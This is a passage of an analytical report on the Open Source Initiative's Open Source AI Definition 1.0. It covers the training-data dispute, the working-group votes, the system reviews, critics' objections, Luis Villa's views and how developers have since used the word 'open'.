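There is little direct evidence on whether people want to retrain models. The RedPajama project tried to reproduce Meta's Llama, although Meta had disclosed little about the training data. One forum participant saw this as proof that people do want to retrain models. Maffulli saw it as an attempt to build a new, similar model under a better licence. He did not expect anyone to rebuild Pythia or OLMo, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), just to check the result, because retraining is expensive and never produces an identical system. In ferraioli's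 view, people must be able to retrain a model even if nobody does so now, and a statistically similar result would be good enough.

The cost of training also limits what releasing the data would achieve. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that only a few actors can provide the computing power and other resources that AI models require. Most people could not retrain a large model even with a perfect copy of its data, but they could search the data and examine samples.

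Debian's developers debated the same choice in 2025. One proposal was stricter than version 1.0. A rival option required only documentation of how to gather and process the data, as its author explained in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025).

### Does a legal obstacle justify the label?

Medical data is the OSI's main example of data that developers should not have to release. It argues that a hospital with a detailed description of the data could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. The FSF also accepts that there can be valid moral reasons to withhold medical data. It would call a system trained on withheld data nonfree, but says that using it could be "ethically excusable" if it helps diagnose disease. A participant in another forum thread, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, thought this was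 very close to the OSI's position. The two organisations do largely agree about what a hospital may do, but the OSI would let the hospital call the resulting system open source.

The FSF's distinction is useful because a legal obstacle explains why a developer withholds data but does not help users study the model. The OSI can reply that a label hardly anyone can earn will not change how companies behave. But the OSI's exception covers much more than medical records. Callaway raised the case of a model trained on Reddit data that every later developer would have to pay for, and ferraioli thought such a model was "not really open source". The OSI compares this kind of data to a part one has to buy for an open hardware design.

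A strict rule would also produce odd results. In the discussion of Sam Johnston's *The Missing Third Leg*, a participant described a model trained on satellite images that anyone could download but the developer had no right to redistribute. Even if the developer published everything else, with exact instructions for downloading the images, the model would still fail the test. Karsten Wade, one of the OSI's volunteer reviewers, proposed a compromise that would admit this model. According to *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, he wanted to keep the open and public classes of data and drop the other two. That would exclude models trained on paid Reddit data, but also models trained on medical data.

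Personal data can sometimes be shared. When someone on a Debian mailing list worried that a full-data rule would cripple good projects, another participant pointed in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2025) to Mozilla's Common Voice, a public dataset of 33,151 recorded hours of speech. Many recordings come with the speaker's age, sex and accent. People donated these recordings, but they may be less willing to share their medical scans.

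The OSI's prediction of a tiny niche has held up less well. In November 2024 the French company Pleias released over 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of permissively licensed text. Ai2 was already publishing models with their training data, and the chipmaker AMD had announced some of its own. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. Those Llama models were capable, though roughly two years old by then.

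Which models could meet a requirement to release training data depends on what counts as open data. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* judged that only some of Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, was entirely free of copyright and privacy questions. If every text in a dataset needs an open licence, OLMo probably fails. Johnston, a developer and one of the most persistent critics of the OSI's draft, would accept data under any licence or none, as long as people can get it. More models could meet that rule, but Reda's objection still applies, because posting the copies is the illegal step.

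### The working groups' votes

The OSI had decided the question partly by vote. In early 2024 it asked the members of its four working groups which components people needed to use, study, modify and share the system each group was examining. A member could vote for a component up to four times, once for each of those purposes. Mer Joyce of Do Big Good then compared each component's total with the average for all components. A component with at least twice the average was "required", one with 1.5 to 2 times the average was "likely required", and one with between 1 and 1.5 times the average was "maybe required".

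The working groups' votes placed training datasets in the "maybe required" category. Joyce explained in *Report on working group recommendations* that version 0.0.6 required only the components above that category because votes dropped sharply at that point. There was little consensus on this. A commenter on *A new draft of the Open Source AI Definition* noted that five of nine people in the BLOOM group and four of five in the Pythia group thought the data was necessary for study. In the OpenCV group, four of nine did.

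Johnston recounted the votes in September 2024. An Open Source Initiative representative gave the total for training datasets as 20 in *We heard you*, a forum thread about objections to the draft. Johnston counted 28, of which 15 were for study, six each for use and modification, and one for sharing. The totals differed because members of the Llama 2 group could also vote minus one, and their negative votes had cancelled positive votes from the other groups. By Johnston's count, Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist who had voted for requiring the data, cast the most negative votes. Zacchiroli replied that if the analysis was right, the voting system was "nonsense".

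The OSI apologised in *We heard you*. It had removed the negative option after the first group because that option made voting too complicated, and it agreed that the minus votes should count as zero. In its final report, it said the corrected tally gave the same results.

Johnston's own figures support the OSI on this point, although he thought the corrected totals supported requiring the data. They cover 27 components with an average of 19.6 votes, so "likely required" would begin at 29.4. Training datasets received 28 votes, just short of that threshold. His figures also show only 25 votes for training, validation and testing code, which the OSI rated as required, but the code narrowly qualifies when another 21 votes for such code, listed in separate rows, are included.

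Johnston also used a clustering algorithm to group components with similar totals. With two groups, training datasets were in "yes", but so were research papers. With three, they were back in "maybe".

Maffulli said the votes had given the OSI a working hypothesis that a definition could perhaps leave the datasets optional and still exclude models like Llama. He did not claim that they showed a consensus. Zacchiroli wanted a stricter standard for anything called "open source AI", but he called the choice a political decision that the OSI was entitled to make, which is a fairer account of it than any vote tally.

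### The review of 13 systems

Volunteers tested the hypothesis on 13 systems, mostly in May 2024. The OSI reported that Pythia, OLMo, Google's T5, and the LLM360 project's Amber and CrystalCoder passed. Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had unsuitable legal terms. BLOOM, Falcon and the code-writing model StarCoder2 would probably pass with a different licence, although StarCoder2 is not on the OSI's list of the 13.

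Most reviewers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the necessary documents online. The OSI gave no verdict on Arctic, OpenCV or Viking. LLM360 certified itself, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for its developer, EleutherAI. Falcon's result also changed; the OSI had earlier said that Falcon would fail even with a suitable licence because its developer did not share data information. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2024), a nonprofit that supports free software projects, objected that the OSI was drawing conclusions from a tiny sample.

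The volunteers tested drafts rather than the final wording, and they barely tested the exception for withheld data. Maffulli noticed that the developers who released their training and data-processing code were the same ones who released their datasets. The reviews therefore suggest that the definition can exclude models like Llama 2, but they do not suggest that anyone can rebuild a model from data information alone.

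The OSI took the reviewers' difficulties as a reason not to certify AI systems. It will approve legal terms, as it does for software, and leave developers to list their components and show that they comply.

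## The reception of version 1.0 and Villa's assessment

Version 1.0 was released on 28 October 2024 with the support of Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed group that maintains a standard for open technology. Their praise was measured. In the Open Source Initiative's announcement (2024), Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, conceded that the rule on training data "may not be a perfect place to be". She feared that a purer standard would backfire because no model builder would meet it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI called the definition a necessary step, and Maffulli himself called it a starting point.

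Meta rejected the definition the same day. A spokesperson said that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions do not cover the complexities of today's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). The OSI had also started from the premise that older definitions fell short, but Llama fails because its licence restricts products with more than 700 million users, a restriction that would disqualify ordinary software too. At a question session the next day, Pamela Chestek of the OSI's board said that a system with a commercial limitation is "just not open source", whatever its developer discloses about the data. Brockmeier (2024) reported the session in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* for LWN, a Linux news site.

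Open Future, a European think tank, took Meta's public disagreement as a sign that the definition was already putting pressure on companies, in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). This is weak evidence, because disagreeing did Meta little harm. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell observed in *Open Source When We Say So* that neither Meta nor OpenAI had given up its own use of "open". The OSI never secured a trademark on "open source", so it cannot forbid anyone to use the phrase. Chestek said the OSI relies largely on "communal shaming".

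### Should the OSI have written a definition at all?

Cassel reported that Stephen O'Grady, a co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk, thought the term "open source" should not be extended to AI at all. Amanda Brock, who runs the British nonprofit OpenUK but was speaking for herself, offered a reason in an interview for *The Open Source AI Definition* (Gall, 2024). She regards AI as a shifting category of products, like cloud or mobile, and thinks it would have been a mistake to define "open source cloud". If something needed a definition, she would define the separate components. Villa had taken a similar approach in 2022 when he replaced the question "is it open?" with "is what open?".

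Tracy Hinds of the OSI's board replied that an AI system is distinct from both software and data and needs its own rules. Her colleague Gaël Blondelle gave a more practical answer at the question session. He said vendors were already calling things open source that clearly were not, and the OSI would have lost ground on its original definition if it had stayed out. This answers O'Grady better, since companies had extended the term without asking anyone. The OSI could still have replied that "open source" describes only software, but it would then have had little to offer lawmakers who had already put the phrase into legislation.

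Open Future suggested that the OSI could instead have picked a different name for systems without open data, or used tiers, as the Linux Foundation does in its Model Openness Framework. But the OSI wanted a single threshold. Maffulli later compared this approach to Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems that both count as open source despite having very different licences.

### Too soon to define?

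In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, published on the Software Freedom Conservancy's blog, Bradley Kühn (2024) objected mainly to the timing. The Conservancy had itself chosen an aspirational statement over a definition. Kühn wrote that for decades he could tell people that anything the OSI called open source gave them all the rights they deserved. He said he no longer could, because the OSAID does not ensure that the public can reproduce the process a developer used to build a system.

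Kühn thinks training only on public data under free licences is the ideal, but he is unsure whether it is the only acceptable course, and he expects the question to take at least a decade to settle. He points out that the OSD came at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted programs such as the GNU C compiler, and that it drew on guidelines Debian had written independently. He argues that the OSI, with so few large language models to examine, was likely to treat whatever their makers did as normal. He also asks where the painters, novelists and musicians were in the drafting, since developers train models on their work.

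Villa wanted the OSI to relabel the text as "recommendations". His best argument is that a definition is hard to take back. Once companies rely on version 1.0, the OSI will find it nearly impossible to tell them that their systems are no longer open source.

The OSI's board had partly answered him two days before he published. Hinds said people had been demanding a definition, telling the OSI "we need this yesterday". Sayeed Choudhury called the text "a stable definition, but it's not permanent", and Chestek expected its principles to last while their implementation changed. But these answers do not address the companies that will have relied on the first version. They are also open to the opposite objection, which Brock made, that lawmakers will hesitate to adopt a definition that keeps changing. The OSI wanted a text that was stable enough for legislation but could still be revised, and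 it is hard to see how it could fully have both.

### The OSI's authority

Mitchell objected that the OSAID accepts only "OSI-approved" licences and terms. The older OSD never mentions the OSI, so under it software could be open source before the OSI had looked at its licence, or even if the OSI refused to approve it. The OSI rejected some licences that met its criteria because they duplicated popular ones.

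The new wording reverses the order. Suppose a lawyer writes a licence specifically for neural networks that lets everyone do anything with the code, data and parameters. A developer who releases a complete system under that licence still has not produced open source AI, in the OSI's sense, until the OSI approves the licence. Mitchell, who had stayed away from the drafting, acknowledged that the phrase might be a mistake. If so, the OSI could easily fix it by requiring terms that meet the OSD's criteria, regardless of who has checked them. The OSI's decision not to certify whole systems limits its power as a gatekeeper, but does not solve the problem with licences.

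Sam Johnston went further and denied that the OSI was competent to do the job. In an essay two weeks before the release, he accused it of ramming through a redefinition "that everybody else hates". He also feared that if the definition proved unworkable, vendors would crowd out genuinely open systems with opaque ones that they called open.

Johnston was right that many of the OSI's oldest supporters were unhappy, though "everybody else" is an exaggeration, since EleutherAI builds open models and supported the text. Brockmeier told the board that people thought it had chased a "shiny ball nobody asked it to chase", and asked how it would regain their trust. Choudhury asked in return what other group was better placed to write a definition. Another director, Thierry Carrez, said that the OSI's traditional community had been heard, along with others, and that some critics were applying the software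 rules they knew best. Hinds was more conciliatory, saying the board had "felt that letdown" and would work to repair relations with developers and lawyers.

Brock also complained that the project had drawn resources away from open source software. Hinds answered that the OSI works on what its "community-elected board" tells it to, and mentioned its other projects, such as ClearlyDefined, which clarifies the licences of software packages. Kühn, who announced that he would run for the board to have the definition repealed, had already pointed out that the OSI's by-laws allow the sitting board to reject an election result, which weakens Hinds's answer. A year after the release, Brock and Perens still opposed the definition, according to FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025).

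### What Villa has said since 2024

No direct verdict by Villa on version 1.0 or its drafts has come to light.

In Intel's podcast *Open Source is Critical Infrastructure*, apparently recorded in mid-2024, Villa talked about how open source people should treat outsiders. He recalled reading about the meeting where the phrase "open source" was coined, and said the 20 or 30 people there were everybody who mattered. The number of people involved has since grown by three or four orders of magnitude. He wished more of the older generation would accept that they can't just wag their fingers and "say, 'Well, that's not open source,'" but have to explain the idea again to each new group, which he called hard work.

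Villa was discussing open source in general, and his remark is compatible with wanting a definition. A few months earlier he had told MIT Technology Review that the community needed to settle on a standard quickly. People need a standard to teach from, though he evidently doubted that reciting it would persuade anyone.

In September 2024, when the OSI's draft was nearly finished, Kate Holterhoff of RedMonk asked Villa about the OSI and about models trained on data that only their developers can see. Villa replied that open source developers are not used to the idea that "our source code itself might be strictly regulated". He said that software is rarely illegal in itself, but sharing a model's training data might break privacy law, copyright law or a contract with the data's supplier.

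Both sides of the dispute could cite this answer. Villa spoke of the data as though it were source code, which is what Perens believes, and then gave the OSI's main reason for not requiring the data's release. He did not say which consideration should decide the matter.

Later in the interview, Villa explained why collecting data had become so contentious. Twenty years earlier, Google copied the web without asking each site, and judges generally approved because search made knowledge easier to find. Villa thinks culture was probably better off for it. But search engines also sent readers and revenue back to the sites, and Silicon Valley companies were much weaker then. He said the industry had not recognized that practices that were "at worst harmless" then are harmful now.

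In February 2025 Villa spoke twice at State of Open Con, OpenUK's conference. The abstract of his talk, State of Open Con's *The End Of The Beginning* (2025), predicts that regulation and new tools will "radically" change open source after a quarter-century of "artisanal, human-centric coding", and raises the question of how people might see this as a fresh start. The next day he joined Brock and Johnston, two of the definition's firmest critics, for a panel, State of Open Con's *The Meaning of Openness and AI* (2025). His appearance with them does not show that he shared their view. Later that month he wrote a blog post about the four freedoms being too focused on developers. This was the closest he came to the OSI's subject, but he did not judge the OSI's text in it.

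By 2026 he was more concerned with who gets access to data. On 11 February Villa (2026) wrote on Mastodon, a social network, that he was not sure how to draw a policy line that protects community sites like LWN, OpenStreetMap and the Wikimedia Foundation's projects ("the LWNs/OSMs/WMFs of the world") without also blocking "socially-beneficial extraction of data from our data monopolist overlords". He added that someone needed to think very hard about this.

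On the Intel podcast, Villa mentioned a paper he had co-written that used the Internet Archive to track changes in websites' terms of service. Many sites had added terms about AI within a year, and he said one could see "the commons being enclosed in real time". Reddit had just changed its rules so that, as he described it, only Google could scrape the site.

This affects the OSAID, though Villa did not make the connection. The OSI accepts a description of the training data partly because others can collect or buy the same material. If a website deals only with companies it chooses, even a perfect list of sources will not help a newcomer rebuild the model. Rules that protect community sites from scraping could have the same effect, even when Villa would welcome the newcomer's purpose.

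### Use of the definition in 2025 and 2026

The OSI's partners had warned in 2023 that European regulators might write their own definition. The regulators did so in the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, almost three months before version 1.0. The Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the parameters, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open source licence. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, and every developer must still publish a summary of the training content.

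Open Future saw the Act and the OSAID as closely aligned, because neither requires developers to release the training data. But only the OSAID requires them to release the training code, so a company could qualify for the exemption with an open-weights model that the OSI would not call open source.

The OSI reviewed progress in August 2025, ten months after the release. Jordan Maris, its EU policy analyst, described a use for data information that does not depend on retraining: a developer who builds on someone else's model needs to know about its data to check for bias, copyright problems and sabotage. The summary in the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) names no law or regulator that had adopted the OSAID. It lists some encouraging developments, including that the makers of IBM's Granite models and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were releasing more of their training code,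 though they may have done so for reasons unrelated to the OSAID.

The same summary describes the OSAID as requiring the complete training data, or detailed information where "distribution isn't possible". Hinds had told Gall much the same in November 2024. Both accounts, like the OSI's published answers, are stricter than the text of version 1.0. The OSI's representatives have thus moved somewhat towards their critics in how they explain the text, but the OSI's page for *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* still carried the original version in July 2026.

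The best evidence on how developers use the word "open" comes from Gabriel Toscano, a master's student at Duke University whom the OSI was mentoring. He searched Hugging Face for models tagged "open" or "open source" and analysed about 20,000 of them. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) reports that 50% to 60% of the models had no licence, so users could not tell what they were allowed to do. About 23% used Apache 2.0, the most common OSI-approved licence. Some used Creative Commons licences, which are not recommended for software.

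Toscano also found more custom licences that use the language of the four freedoms but restrict some of those freedoms. Alibaba's Qwen licence limits use in products with more than 100 million active users. Llama 4's licence bars some uses in the EU. Others refer to an acceptable-use policy on a separate web page, which the company can change later. These terms matter beyond the original models because most developers build on existing ones. Qwen alone was the base for about 2.5% of all models on Hugging Face.

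The search results were noisy, and Toscano studied labels and licences rather than testing models against the OSAID. Even so, a model with no licence, or with a limit on users, fails the definition regardless of its training data. Much of the field was therefore not close to qualifying, even without the disputed requirement on training data.

Llama and Qwen models under those custom licences cannot meet the definition. OLMo passed the OSI's review in 2024, which shows that a capable developer can comply. There is no official ruling on newer models because the OSI leaves developers to make their own case. Many people in the field don't wait for a ruling. Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment* is an interview with Heather Meeker, who attended the San Francisco meeting with Villa in 2023, and it uses "open source AI" when discussing open-weight models. An essay on OpenUK's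 website sides with O'Grady, arguing that no AI is open source in the sense that software is. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* calls open weights "just table stakes", a minimum, and warns that developers are moving more of a product's behaviour into the weights, where outsiders can't inspect or edit it.

### Did newcomers redefine "open"?

In the passage of his essay that *Tagged Cooltech* quotes, Villa expected machine learning to bring in newcomers who would redefine "open", and he hoped they would learn "both from past lessons and from new contexts". He has not compared this forecast with what happened after version 1.0; this report makes that comparison.

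Villa was largely right that the meaning of "open" would shift. Many developers now use it to mean that anyone can download the parameters, and many attach no licence, which suggests that they do not share the older movement's interest in licensing. The older norms persist to some extent, since Apache 2.0 is still the most common choice among those who do pick a licence. Villa was less accurate about who would redefine the term. Meta and Alibaba have had much more influence than a crowd of newcomers could, because so many people build on their models and accept their terms.
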